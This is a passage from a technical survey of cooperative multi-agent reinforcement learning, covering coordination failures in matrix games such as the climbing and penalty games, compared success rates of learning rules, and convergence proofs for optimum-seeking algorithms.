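The fault can occur only with at least three actions. With two, both players' averages would have to favour the worse convention. Each mismatch payoff counts for the better convention in one player's comparison and for the worse convention in the other's, so the mismatches cancel when the two comparisons are added. The sum would then imply that the worse convention has a higher payoff than the better one, which is false.

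### Equal optima, noise and experimenting partners

Learners can miss the optimum for other reasons too, and a rule that cures one fault may not cure the rest.

In the penalty game with k = 0, actions a and c both look better than b, so there is no relative overgeneralization. But the players must still coordinate, either both choosing a or both choosing c. A planner who treats the game as one decision over nine joint actions can take either optimum. Garrido-Merchán points out that this treatment keeps the optimal value but loses information about which optimum each player will choose.

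Noisy rewards cause a different problem. Spiros Kapetanakis and Daniel Kudenko made two noisy versions of the climbing game in 2002. In the partly noisy version, (b, b) pays 14 or 0 with equal probability. In the fully noisy version, every outcome has two equally likely rewards, with the same averages as before:

| | Player 2 chooses a | Player 2 chooses b | Player 2 chooses c |
|---|---|---|---|
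| Player 1 chooses a | 10 or 12 | 5 or −65 | 8 or −8 |
| Player 1 chooses b | 5 or −65 | 14 or 0 | 12 or 0 |
| Player 1 chooses c | 5 or −5 | 5 or −5 | 10 or 0 |

An independent learner that gets 14 from b and then 0 can't tell whether its partner did something different or its luck changed.

Partners who keep experimenting can also drive a team away from an optimum it has already found. Suppose k is −100 in the penalty game and both players have settled on (a, a), but each still picks an action at random a fraction ε of the time. Action a then earns 10 − 40ε on average, which is less than b earns once ε is above about a quarter. Larger teams suffer more because at least one agent is experimenting more often. If ten agents each experiment 5% of the time, at least one does so in 40% of rounds.

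In *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, Fulda and Ventura derived a theorem from a list of such faults. Learners that all prefer the same joint outcomes will act optimally if each learns a best response to the others, only one joint action is optimal, and no player's best response rules out that joint action. Fulda and Ventura call a violation of the last condition "action shadowing".

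### Claus and Boutilier's results

Claus and Boutilier used the Q-learning rule given earlier for updating Q(x). Their players chose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where T is a temperature that falls over time. Choices are nearly random while T is high, but once it is low, players almost always take the action with the highest estimate.

The first experiment used the game in which both conventions have a payoff of 10. Independent learners and joint-action learners both soon coordinated, with joint-action learners only slightly quicker. The independent learners reached each convention in about half of 100 trials.

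In the penalty game, the share of trials that reached an optimum fell as the penalty grew from 0 to −100. The plotted results are for joint-action learners, but independent learners followed the same pattern. Early random play leaves both players with low value estimates for a and c, so they stop choosing those actions, and b then does well because the partner also plays b. Joint-action learners at (b, b) have learned that (a, a) has a higher payoff, but neither player can gain by switching alone.

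In the climbing game, the players took the path described above, from (c, c) to (b, b), in a run of about 2,500 rounds. Joint-action learners were slow to take the last step because a player that had seen its partner choose c many times needed a lot of contrary evidence before following the partner to b. Using only recent rounds to predict the partner helped in preliminary tests.

Claus and Boutilier also state a theorem that both kinds of learner play some deterministic equilibrium with probability approaching 1, if experimentation fades at a suitable rate and players increasingly choose what looks best. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium they reach, and corrections become slower as experimentation fades.

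How quickly experimentation fades can matter as much as the size of the penalty. Matignon and colleagues ran ordinary independent Q-learners on the penalty game with k = −100, for 3,000 rounds in each of 1,000 trials, and changed only the rate at which the temperature fell:

| Temperature after t rounds | Trials that reached an optimum |
|---|---|
| 5,000 × 0.9ᵗ | 0% |
| 5,000 × 0.99ᵗ | 62% |
| 5,000 × 0.995ᵗ | 84% |
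| 5,000 × 0.997ᵗ | 97% |
| 5,000 × 0.998ᵗ | 73% |

With the fastest cooling, players stop experimenting before they have learned much. With the slowest, the temperature is still about 12 when the trial ends, high enough for players to choose b often even if they rate a at 10. Intermediate cooling rates give good results, but these also depend on a learning rate of 0.9, which makes each estimate close to the last reward. A player whose estimate for a has fallen to −100 needs only two matches in a row to bring it back to 8.9. Plain Q-learning can therefore succeed in the penalty game, but the cooling schedule has to suit the game, and a designer facing a new task doesn't know the right schedule in advance.

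Claus and Boutilier's remedy for joint-action learners used the best payoff that each action could bring, which these learners can look up. Scoring actions by that payoff alone worked badly, because a and c tie at 10. When k was −10, learners reached an optimum every time if they multiplied that payoff by the estimated chance that the partner would choose the matching action. They also reached an optimum every time if they averaged the best possible payoff and the ordinary expected one, and they incurred fewer penalties while learning.

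### Rules that give bad rewards less weight

Claus and Boutilier thought little could be done for independent learners, which have no such table, but later researchers found several rules that help. Under these rules, a player does not count a bad reward fully against its own action, because the partner's action may have caused it.

Kapetanakis and Kudenko's frequency-maximum heuristic leaves the Q-learning update alone and changes how players choose. A player scores action x as

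Q(x) + w · F(x) · M(x),

where M(x) is the highest reward x has ever brought, F(x) is the fraction of tries that brought it, and w is a weight. Against a random partner in the climbing game, a has a Q of −6.33 and brings its maximum of 11 a third of the time. If w is 10, its score is 30.3, compared with 17.7 for b and 18.3 for c. Matignon and colleagues later replaced the score with (1 − F)Q + FM. Their version, which they call recursive, also updates F as a running average and keeps a player on its current action until another has a strictly higher score, which helps with equal optima.

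Hysteretic Q-learning, also by Matignon and colleagues, changes the update. If a player gets reward r from action x, then

- Q(x) ← Q(x) + λ(r − Q(x)) if r is at least Q(x)
- Q(x) ← Q(x) + μ(r − Q(x)) if r is lower,

where μ is smaller than λ. If λ is 0.1 and μ is 0.01, player 1's estimates against a random partner hover around 6.7 for a, 4.8 for b and 4.2 for c. In this game a looks best to both players once they learn from good news more than seven times as fast as from bad.

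Lenient learning ignores bad rewards early on and takes them seriously later. In Wei and Luke's version, each action has its own temperature T, which starts at 50 and shrinks by 0.5% every time the player uses the action. The player always learns from a reward at least as high as its estimate. It learns from a lower one only with probability

1 − exp(−1/(θT)),

where θ sets how long the leniency lasts. If θ is 10, a new learner accepts 0.2% of disappointing rewards, and by the time T has dropped to 0.1 it accepts 63%. The temperatures also control how randomly the player chooses. When their average falls below 2, the player stops experimenting altogether. Wei and Luke added this cutoff to avoid numerical overflow and found that it also protects good outcomes. In one run without it, both players rated a highest after about 2,000 rounds of the fully noisy climbing game, and then experiments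 at different times drove them to (c, c).

The next table gives player 1's scores for a, b and c, in that order, when the partner acts at random and the learning rates are small enough to average out random variation.

| Rule | No noise | Only (b, b) noisy | All outcomes noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −6.3, −5.7, 1.7 | −6.3, −5.7, 1.7 | −6.3, −5.7, 1.7 |
| Frequency-maximum, w = 10 | 30.3, 17.7, 18.3 | 30.3, 17.7, 18.3 | 13.7, 17.7, 18.3 |
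| Hysteretic, rates 0.1 and 0.01 | 6.7, 4.8, 4.2 | 6.7, 6.1, 4.2 | 7.0, 8.3, 6.7 |
| Highest reward only | 11, 7, 5 | 11, 14, 5 | 12, 14, 10 |

Every rule except the plain average ranks a first when there is no noise, but none does when all outcomes are noisy. A lenient learner starts out behaving much like the rule in the bottom row and gradually moves towards plain averaging, so it may overrate b at first. It can recover because a player that has stopped experimenting updates only its estimate for the action it is using. As the player begins to count the zeros from b, its estimate for b falls while its estimate for a stays high, and it eventually tries a again. If both players do this at about the same time, they reach the optimum.

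### Success rates

Two studies compared these rules on the climbing game. Matignon and colleagues ran 500 trials of up to 5,000 rounds, and Wei and Luke ran 10,000 trials of 15,000 rounds. Both tuned each rule before testing it. The table shows how often the players learned (a, a).

| Rule | Study | No noise | Only (b, b) noisy | All outcomes noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | Matignon and colleagues | 16% | not tested | not tested |
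| Plain Q-learning | Wei and Luke | 17% | 18% | 18% |
| Hysteretic | Matignon and colleagues | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Hysteretic | Wei and Luke | 100% | 75% | 26% |
| Frequency-maximum, recursive | Matignon and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Frequency-maximum, original | Wei and Luke | 99.6% | 98.6% | 39% |
| Swing between optimistic or neutral | Wei and Luke | 100% | 99.95% | 87% |
| Lenient | Wei and Luke | 99.99% | 99.3% | 90% |

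The later "swing" rule is related to the recursive heuristic and also works in games with changing states. Distributed Q-learning, which never lowers an estimate, found the optimum in every trial without noise, but in only 7% and 28% of trials when the payoff for (b, b) was noisy.

The studies agree closely about plain Q-learning, and both found that noise badly hurts hysteretic learning. They disagree about lenient learning. Matignon and colleagues left it out because it was hard to tune and, according to earlier work, performed about as well as the frequency-maximum heuristic. Wei and Luke found it far better than the original heuristic when everything was noisy. Each team invented at least one of the rules it tested and did the tuning itself, so small gaps between the leading rules don't mean much, but the gap between 90% and 39% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

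Tuning also gave the rules an advantage they would not have in practice. Wei and Luke set θ to 10 for the fully noisy game and to ten million for the noiseless game, where the lenient learner therefore ignored virtually every disappointing reward. The lenient learner's success rate in the noiseless game also dropped quickly when its initial estimates were above 10, because it then treated most real rewards as disappointing and ignored them.

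These success rates also assume that both players use the same rule. When Wei and Luke paired a lenient learner with a plain Q-learner on the noiseless climbing game, the pair found the optimum in 27 of 10,000 trials, and in only 7 when the partner was a hysteretic learner at its default settings. Earlier work had given an example in which a frequency-maximum learner made up for a weaker partner, but *Can Good Learners Always Compensate for Poor Learners?* (Sullivan, Panait and colleagues, 2005) argues that this does not hold in general. A forgiving learner's value estimate for action a stays high, but that doesn't make an unforgiving partner choose a.

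The learning rules' success rates differ more in larger teams. Matignon and colleagues extended the penalty game to as many as five players and added noise to the payoff of the mediocre equilibrium. Plain Q-learning reached an optimum in 98% of trials with three players but only 6% with four. Hysteretic learning fell from 98% to 14%, while the recursive heuristic still reached an optimum in 92% of four-player trials.

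### Optimism as a taste for risk

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, offer a common explanation for rules of this kind. They replace the average payoff with

(1/β) log E[exp(βr)],

where r is the payoff and β is positive. This is how a gambler who likes risk would value an uncertain payoff. As β approaches 0 it becomes the ordinary average, and as β grows it approaches the highest possible payoff. The formula also has a second reading. The player imagines that everyone will play better than they do now, but pays a price for imagining play that is very different from actual play.

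In the climbing game with a random partner, player 1's values at β = 0.2 are 6.0 for a, 4.5 for b and 2.3 for c. Both players rank a first when β is above about 0.13.

Optimism of this kind doesn't remove the bad equilibria. If players never randomise, imagining any other play incurs an infinite penalty, so the optimistic value equals the real one. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove that a deterministic joint policy is a stationary point of the optimistic objective exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. The outcome (b, b) is therefore still a stationary point, and optimism can help only by changing which starting points lead to it.

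Favoring risk also does not solve the problem of noise, because it makes occasional high rewards attractive whether they come from the partner's choice or from randomness in the game. Applied to individual rewards in the fully noisy game, the formula with β = 0.2 values action a at 7.4 and action b at 8.4. When only (b, b) is noisy, it values a at 6.0 and b at 7.0.

Zhang and colleagues tested learners on a small grid with a safe cell and a better cell surrounded by penalties. Ordinary gradient learners concentrated on the safe cell and optimistic ones on the better cell. They also tested a task in which two agents keep a ball centred on a table. The best of three optimistic settings averaged 169.2 over ten runs, hysteretic learning 167.9 and plain Q-learning 167.1. The standard deviations for the first two were 1.6 and 2.0, so ten runs are too few to rank them confidently. Zhang and colleagues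 explain why optimistic rules help, but they did not test their method on the climbing game, and their results give no reason to reorder the methods in the table above.

*Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) uses the same games to test whether gradient learners reach the optimum more often when the play they learn from reflects the true frequency of each joint action. Its tests include the climbing game, the penalty game and all 21 structurally distinct two-by-two games without conflict. Better sampling can reduce errors from unlucky samples, but it can't remove relative overgeneralization, because action *a* has the worst or nearly the worst average payoff against a random partner even when the averages are exact.

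*QSIM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which also tests on matrix games, describes the opposite danger, that optimism can lead a team to overestimate when it learns joint values centrally and then takes the highest estimate. If the estimates have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the highest can overstate the true maximum by up to σ√(2N log A) on average, for N agents with A actions each. With three actions each, the bound is about 2.1σ for two agents and 4.7σ for ten.

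Two papers recommend risk aversion instead for agents that will meet unfamiliar partners. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) trained pairs of chasers to catch a runner in a game of tag. Ordinary independent learners did well with the partners they had trained with and much worse with new ones. Risk-averse learners did slightly worse in training, but their performance barely dropped with new partners. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) also attributes better play with unfamiliar partners to risk aversion, in a game modelled on the cooking game Overcooked.

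The two recommendations are compatible because they apply to different partners. Choosing a in the climbing game makes sense when the partner learns by the same forgiving rule and will soon choose a too. If the partner is a stranger who might choose anything, c is the better action.

### From nine outcomes to larger tasks

In games this small, a researcher can compute the optimum, introduce one difficulty at a time and repeat a run thousands of times. This makes it possible to prove that a learning rule fails for a particular reason. A success is weaker evidence, because a rule that needs thousands of rounds to learn a game with nine joint actions may be far too slow for one with millions. These games also can't show how often real tasks contain such difficulties, since Claus and Boutilier chose the payoffs to create them.

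A learning rule's rank can also change from one task to another. Matignon and colleagues tested win-or-learn-fast, a rule that changes a player's behaviour quickly when the player is doing worse than usual and slowly when it is doing better. Players using this rule never reached the optimum in the noiseless climbing game. But when two simulated predators had to catch a moving prey, win-or-learn-fast and hysteretic learning did best, with around 40 captures per 1,000 steps. Distributed Q-learning, which had solved the noiseless climbing game every time, resulted in about 25.

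The number of agents is also a poor guide to difficulty. In another test by Matignon and colleagues, 270 actuators learned to push an object across a surface, but only the 16 or so under and beside the object affected it at any moment. After 300 trials, plain Q-learners brought the object to its goal in about 20 steps, compared with about three under perfect play. Matignon and colleagues regard matrix games as models of the tight interactions among a few agents within such larger systems.

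## Proofs for learning rules designed to find the optimum

A gradient learner at a poor equilibrium gets no sign that anything better exists. At (B, B) in the two-convention game, its slope towards A is −1, whether the payoff at (A, A) is 2 or 2 million. A rule that finds the optimum from every starting point therefore can't just follow the slope. Its agents have to try actions that currently look worse, and favour the best outcome over mediocre ones once they have found it.

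Researchers have designed several rules of this kind and proved that teams using them reach the optimum or spend nearly all their time there. The rules differ in what each agent has to observe, and all of them can be very slow.

### Keeping only improvements

Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller (2000) introduced in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, is the simplest. In a game with one state, each agent records the highest reward that each of its actions has ever brought and ignores anything lower, on the assumption that a teammate's experiment caused the disappointment. In a game with changing states, an agent that takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′ computes

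q = r + γ maxᵤ Q(s′, u),

where γ is the discount factor. It replaces its estimate Q(s, a) with q if q is higher, and otherwise leaves the estimate alone. In the version that Matignon and colleagues set out, every estimate starts at the lowest possible reward, and agents take a random action a small fraction of the time.

Like the recursive frequency-maximum heuristic, the rule keeps an agent on its current action until another action has a strictly higher estimate. Suppose two players of the penalty game have settled on b, which pays 2, and then both try a in the same round. Both raise their estimate for a to 10 and switch to it. If they later try c together, their estimates for c also rise to 10, but neither switches because c is no better than a, so they never end up with one player at a and the other at c.

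The proof for games with one state and no noise relies on all agents receiving the same reward. When a joint action earns more than every earlier one, each agent raises its estimate for its own action and adopts that action at once. The joint action they play when not exploring is therefore always the best they have found so far. Through exploration, the agents eventually try every joint action, so the team reaches the optimum. The guarantee also holds for games with several states if rewards and transitions between states are deterministic. Each agent needs to observe only the state, its own actions and its own rewards.

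Learners may take a long time to find the optimum. If two players each experiment 10% of the time with three actions, they try any particular pair of untested actions together about once in 900 rounds. If ten agents with two actions each normally play B and each tries A in 5% of rounds, all ten try A together about once in 10¹³ rounds.

Noise is a worse problem because it can make the rule settle permanently on the wrong action. Suppose a match on B in the two-convention game yields 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. B is still worth 1 on average, and A is still worth 2. But the first time the agents receive 10, both record that value for B. They switch to B permanently, because A never yields more than 2, and earn half the optimum on average. Making the 10 rarer only delays the switch. If its probability is 0.001, B is worth 0.01 on average, and receiving 10 once still makes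 the agents switch.

Random moves between states have the same effect, because each agent remembers the best state its action ever led to. *Logical Team Q-learning* (2020) describes the rule's performance in such settings as very poor. Hysteretic and lenient learners avoid some of this trouble, but the evidence for them comes from experiments rather than proofs.

Lauer and Riedmiller later found a way to cope with noise that still doesn't require agents to see one another's actions. As Matignon and colleagues describe it, each agent keeps a numbered list of estimates, and all the agents independently select the same number in each round. Each number always refers to the same joint action, so an agent can average the rewards from that joint action. This method also has a convergence proof, but the list needs an entry for every joint action in every state, so it quickly becomes unmanageable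 as teams grow.

### Log-linear learning

In log-linear learning, agents make mistakes deliberately, and the more payoff a mistake loses, the less often they make it. In each round, one randomly chosen agent reconsiders its action while the others repeat theirs. It calculates the payoff of each of its actions against the others' current actions, then picks an action with probability proportional to exp(u/τ), where u is that action's payoff. The temperature τ controls randomness as it did in Claus and Boutilier's experiments, but here it stays fixed.

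If the agents go on like this indefinitely, the share of rounds they spend at each joint action is proportional to exp(payoff/τ). In the two-convention game with τ = 0.25, the weights are e⁸ ≈ 2,981 for (A, A), e⁴ ≈ 55 for (B, B), and 1 for each mismatch. The team therefore spends 98.1% of rounds at the optimum and 1.8% at the worse convention.

To see why, compare how often play moves in each direction between two joint actions that differ in one agent's choice. From (B, B), play moves to (A, B) in the next round with probability 0.009, because player 1 must be the one chosen and must then pick A against B. The reverse move has probability 0.491, which is 54.6 times as high. But under the weights above, the team is at (B, B) 54.6 times as often as at (A, B), so the two moves happen equally often. The same is true of every such pair, so these shares don't change once play has reached them.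 Every joint action can lead to every other, so no other shares are stable, and play approaches these from any start.

*Team-Fictitious Play for Reaching Team-Nash Equilibrium in Multi-team Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2024) states a general bound before extending the rule to competing teams. The long-run average payoff falls short of the optimum by at most τ log|A|, where |A| is the number of joint actions. In the example, the bound is 0.35 and the true shortfall is 0.02. Many rules are proven to reach some equilibrium in potential games, but only log-linear learning and its variants are known to reach the one with the highest potential, according to *Finite-time convergence to an $\epsilon$-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024).

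Log-linear learning requires more information than distributed Q-learning, because each agent must know the payoffs its untried actions would give against its teammates' current ones. A variant called binary log-linear learning needs only two payoffs per round, one for the current action and one for a randomly chosen alternative, and Maddux and colleagues prove that it takes a similar time. They also show that the guarantee still holds with small amounts of noise in the payoffs.

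The rule also needs a way to ensure that only one agent reconsiders at a time. If each agent instead reconsiders independently with a small probability δ in each round, the long-run shares approach the original ones as δ shrinks. With two agents and δ = 0.01, both reconsider in 0.5% of the rounds in which at least one does. But neither reconsiders in 98% of all rounds, so learning takes about 50 times as long.

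### The wait at the worse convention

A lower temperature gives the optimum a larger share, but it also makes agents slower to leave B. To get from (B, B) to (A, A), one player has to choose A although this lowers the payoff from 1 to 0, and the other has to follow before the first goes back. This takes about 2 × exp(1/τ) rounds on average when τ is small. The exact figures for the two-convention game are:

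| Temperature τ | Long-run share of rounds at (A, A) | Average rounds to get from (B, B) to (A, A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 18 |
| 0.25 | 98.1% | 112 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 44,000 |
| 0.05 | 99.9999998% | 970 million |

Larger teams need lower temperatures because they have more inferior joint actions. In the ten-agent game where everyone receives 2 if all choose A and otherwise receives the fraction who choose B, a team at τ = 0.25 spends only 24% of rounds at the optimum and the rest at the other 1,023 joint actions. At τ = 0.125, the share at the optimum rises to 98.6%, but a team that starts with everyone at B needs about 65,000 rounds on average to get there. That is slow, but gradient flow from independent uniform starts rarely reaches this optimum.

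For games in general, Maddux and colleagues proved the first bound on how many rounds log-linear learning needs. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and at least four actions per agent, the bound is proportional to exp(4/τ). The required τ depends on the gap between the best and second-best values of the potential. For a given gap, the bound grows as a power of 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable shortfall, while earlier bounds for special classes of games grew exponentially in 1/ε.

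The bound can be far larger than the number of rounds agents need. Suppose two agents have four actions each, one joint action pays 1, another pays 0.5 and the rest pay 0, and the designer accepts a shortfall of 0.1. If the two good outcomes share no action, the theorem requires a τ of about 0.078 and guarantees the result after about 10²⁶ rounds. At that temperature, agents stuck at the outcome worth 0.5 would find the better one in about 600 rounds.

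The bound also grows exponentially with the number of agents. Maddux and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable without further assumptions, because finding a near-maximum of a general potential function is NP-complete. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number choosing each action matters, and the bound depends on Nᴬ instead of Aᴺ, where N is the number of agents and A is the number of actions per agent. For ten agents with four actions each, Aᴺ is about a million and Nᴬ is ten thousand.

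Agents can also use log-linear learning in games where the state changes. In *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams*, Donmez, Unlu and Sayin (2023) treat each state as a separate game whose payoffs are the agents' current estimates of long-run value. Whenever play returns to a state, the agents apply log-linear learning to its game, responding to what their teammates last did there. They then update their value estimates based on how the team has been playing.

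The estimates keep changing, and the optimum the agents are trying to reach changes with them. Donmez, Unlu and Sayin's proof handles this by letting the estimates change more and more slowly, so that play in each state has time to adjust. The team ends close to the optimum, with a calculable error, but every agent has to see all the others' actions. In an earlier version, in *Episodic Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (2022), all the agents instead kept their estimates fixed for whole episodes at a time.

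### Content and discontent agents

In *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, Marden, Young and Pao (2011) proposed a rule for agents that see only their own actions and payoffs. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Each agent remembers a benchmark action and a benchmark payoff, and is either content or discontent.

- A content agent plays its benchmark action, except that it tries another with probability ε^c, where c is at least the number of agents.
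- A discontent agent picks an action at random.
- If a content agent's action and payoff both match its benchmarks, nothing changes.
- In all other cases, the agent adopts its latest action and payoff u as benchmarks. It is then content with probability ε^(1 − u) and discontent otherwise.

To apply the rule to the two-convention game, we divide all payoffs by 2.5, so that (A, A) pays 0.8 and (B, B) pays 0.4. We set ε to 0.01 and c to 2. When both players are content, each experiments on average once in 10,000 rounds, whichever convention they follow. An experiment changes the payoff for both, and both almost always become discontent and start choosing at random. If they then choose (A, A), both become content at once with probability 0.01^0.4, or about 0.16. The probability for (B, B) is 0.01^1.2, or about 0.004.

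Under this rule, the better convention is much easier to settle into and both conventions are about equally easy to leave, whereas under log-linear learning the better one is harder to leave. As ε shrinks, the share of time the agents spend at the optimum under this rule approaches 1.

The guarantee covers any game with generic payoffs, which excludes special cases such as a group of agents whose actions never affect anyone outside it. It is about the sum of all the agents' payoffs, so it applies even when their interests conflict. The agents don't need to communicate or know anything about the game.

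But learning can be extremely slow. With ten agents, c must be at least 10. Even with c = 10 and ε as large as 0.1, each content agent experiments about once in ten billion rounds, so a team that has become content with a poor convention will wait about a billion rounds before anyone tries anything else. The rule as stated also needs exact payoffs. If noise makes every payoff slightly different from the last, no content agent ever sees its benchmark again, and the team keeps falling back into random play.

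### Aspiration levels when the state changes

In a game with changing states, a single payoff is weak evidence of how good a policy is, because the policy's effects continue over many later steps. An agent needs time to evaluate its policy, and its teammates may change theirs in the meantime. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2019), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, solved this problem for agents that see the state but not one another's actions. To their knowledge, theirs was the first proof that independent learners can reach the team optimum when states change at random.

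They divide time into long exploration phases. Throughout a phase, each agent sticks to a baseline policy, which assigns one action to each state, and departs from it only for a small fraction of random actions. Since nobody changes policy during the phase, each agent faces a stationary environment, and ordinary Q-learning gives it reliable estimates of long-run cost. (Yongacoglu and colleagues write of costs to be minimised instead of payoffs.)

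At the end of the phase, each agent adds up the estimated long-run cost of its policy over all states. This total is its cost score. It compares the score with its aspiration level, which is the lowest score from a fixed number of recent phases plus a small tolerance. What it does next depends on the result:

- If the score meets the aspiration level, the agent is satisfied. With a small probability γ (here an experimentation rate, not a discount factor), it draws a new policy at random. Otherwise it keeps its policy if that is a best reply, and may switch to a best reply if it isn't.
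- If the score is too high, the agent draws a random policy with a much larger probability κ. The rest of the time it can follow any update rule the designer likes, such as switching to a best reply.

The agents then reset their estimates and begin the next phase.

The score works as a signal because, in a team, an optimal joint policy gives every agent a lower score than any suboptimal joint policy does. Once the agents have visited the optimum recently enough to remember it, they all become dissatisfied whenever they leave it, and they all search at the same time. A team stuck at a poor convention needs this simultaneous search because no agent can improve the outcome alone.

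The limited memory protects against lucky errors. If an agent once underestimated its costs and kept that score forever, it could never be satisfied again. But agents with a limited memory may forget the optimum, and some may never have visited it. In either case they can be satisfied with something worse, so satisfied agents also have to experiment occasionally.

### A bound on the time spent at the optimum

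Yongacoglu and colleagues begin their proof with an idealised procedure in which agents know whether their joint policy is optimal. The agents experiment at rate γ if it is and at rate κ if it isn't. Let μ be the long-run share of phases that they spend at an optimal joint policy, and let agent i have mᵢ possible policies.

If the joint policy is optimal, it can change only if somebody experiments, because every agent is already playing a best reply. The team therefore stays at an optimum with probability at least 1 − Σγᵢ. If the joint policy isn't optimal, every agent might experiment at once and happen to draw its part of a particular optimal policy. This has probability

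R = (κ₁/m₁) × (κ₂/m₂) × … × (κₙ/mₙ).

In the long run, the share of phases at an optimum is the same from one phase to the next, so

μ ≥ μ(1 − Σγᵢ) + (1 − μ)R.

Rearranging gives

μ ≥ 1 − Σγᵢ / (Σγᵢ + R).

The team is at an optimum most of the time if satisfied agents experiment rarely compared with R. Making κ larger also helps.

Yongacoglu and colleagues tested the full algorithm on a game with two agents, two actions and two states, one low-penalty and one high-penalty. If both agents choose the action that matches the current state, the next state is the low-penalty one with probability 0.95. Otherwise, it is the high-penalty one with probability 0.95. In the high-penalty state, the agents can incur a penalty of 10 and probably stay there, or incur a penalty of 13 and probably leave. The team optimum is for both agents always to match the state, but there are three worse equilibria, including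 one in which both always choose the wrong action.

Each agent has four policies because it chooses between two actions in each of two states. In one set of runs, dissatisfied agents always drew a random policy, so κ was 1 and R was 1/16. The table compares the bound with the simulated share of phases at the optimum. It also gives the exact share for the idealised procedure, which is slightly above the bound because an experimenting agent redraws its old policy a quarter of the time.

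| Rate γ for satisfied agents | Lower bound | Exact share, idealised procedure | Simulated share, full algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.432 |
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.776 |
| 0.005 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.864 |
| 0.001 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.952 |

The full algorithm comes within about three percentage points of the ideal each time. At the lowest rate it falls below the bound, which is possible because the bound applies only to agents that know when they are at the optimum.

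For the full algorithm, Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that the probability of being at an optimum eventually stays above any chosen level below 1, provided the designer makes γ small enough, then the memory long enough, and then the phases long enough. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and its requirements are far stricter than the settings used in the simulation. For the game above with γ = 0.001 and a target probability of 90%, the proof requires a memory of at least 380 million phases, while the simulated agents remembered 50.

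If the designer knows a cost level between the optimal cost and the cost of any suboptimal policy, the agents can use it as a fixed aspiration level. They then settle at an optimal policy with probability 1, provided that satisfied agents experiment less and less over time and the phases are long enough. A badly chosen level can leave the agents satisfied with a poor policy or never satisfied.

### From two agents to five

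In the small test game, dissatisfied agents that choose at random need an average of 16 phases of 5,000 steps each, or about 80,000 steps, to find the optimum. With five agents, ten states and two actions, each agent has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies, so even with κ = 1, R is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. Random search would then need about 10¹⁵ phases, which would take roughly 180,000 years at 5,000 steps per phase and a million steps per second. For the bound to reach 0.95, each satisfied agent could experiment at most about once in 10¹⁷ phases.

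These figures describe random search, which is all the bound assumes. The bound has to hold whatever dissatisfied agents do when they aren't experimenting, so it excludes any benefit from sensible behaviour. In another set of simulations by Yongacoglu and colleagues, dissatisfied agents mostly switched to best replies and drew a random policy only 11% of the time. With γ = 0.01, the bound for this case is 0.04, but the team was at the optimum in 90% of phases. Best replies can therefore speed up the search a great deal, though nobody has shown by how much in larger games. They can also repeatedly lead a team back to the same poor equilibrium.

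The phases must begin and end at the same time for every agent. Donmez and colleagues, whose logit-Q rule does not use phases, point out that this already requires some coordination.

### Learners that see every action

The five-agent problem is hard because the agents can't see one another's actions. There are 32 joint actions in each of the ten states, so a learner that sees the joint actions has to estimate only 320 values, which ordinary Q-learning can do without difficulty.

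Agents that see one another's actions can each keep this table, but they still have to coordinate. Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners could learn that (A, A) has a higher payoff and still play (B, B). *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games* (Wang and Sandholm, 2002) introduced optimal adaptive learning, which solves this coordination problem.

Each agent uses its table to build a virtual game for every state. A joint action has a payoff of 1 in this game if its estimated value is within a small tolerance of the best, and 0 otherwise. For the two-convention game, the virtual payoff is 1 for (A, A) and 0 for every other joint action. A player at the poor convention, (B, B), no longer loses anything by switching to A, and once one player has switched, the other gains by switching too.

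In the virtual game, each agent samples from its memory of recent rounds and plays a best reply to the sample, choosing at random among equally good replies. If everything in the sample is consistent with one optimal joint action, and the sample includes an optimal joint action, the agent instead repeats its own part of the most recent optimum. This keeps agents from drifting between equally good optima.

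The tolerance has to shrink over time, but more slowly than the errors in the estimates. If it shrank faster, noise could make two equally good joint actions look different, and agents could exclude an optimum by mistake. Wang and Sandholm prove that, under this condition and with enough memory, the agents converge to an optimal equilibrium with probability 1 in any team game with finitely many states and actions. The guarantee holds even when rewards are noisy, because agents average the rewards for each joint action instead of keeping the highest.

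Wang and Sandholm give no rate of convergence either. The table grows exponentially with the number of agents, so twenty agents with two actions each have about a million joint actions in every state. Each agent must also observe all its teammates, which agents in many real teams can't do.

### Why the long run can be so long

All of these rules rely on chance to bring the team to the optimum at least once, which becomes less likely as more agents have to change together. If each of n agents independently makes the necessary change with probability x, all of them make it in the same round with probability xⁿ. Log-linear learning lets agents change one at a time, but if every intermediate step lowers the payoff, the agents must make several unlikely moves before any agent reverses an earlier one.

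If a learning rule has agents experiment forever, experimenting more often makes them find the optimum sooner but also leave it sooner.

No learning rule can find the optimum quickly in every common-payoff game. Suppose one joint action has a payoff of 1 and all the others have a payoff of 0. Until the team finds that joint action, every reward is 0, so the agents can't tell where to look. Even a central controller that never repeats a failed attempt has to try about half of all the joint actions on average, which is more than 500,000 for ten agents with four actions each. A rule can be fast only in games where the payoffs of other joint actions help the agents locate the optimum.

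## Experiments with neural-network teams in simulated tasks

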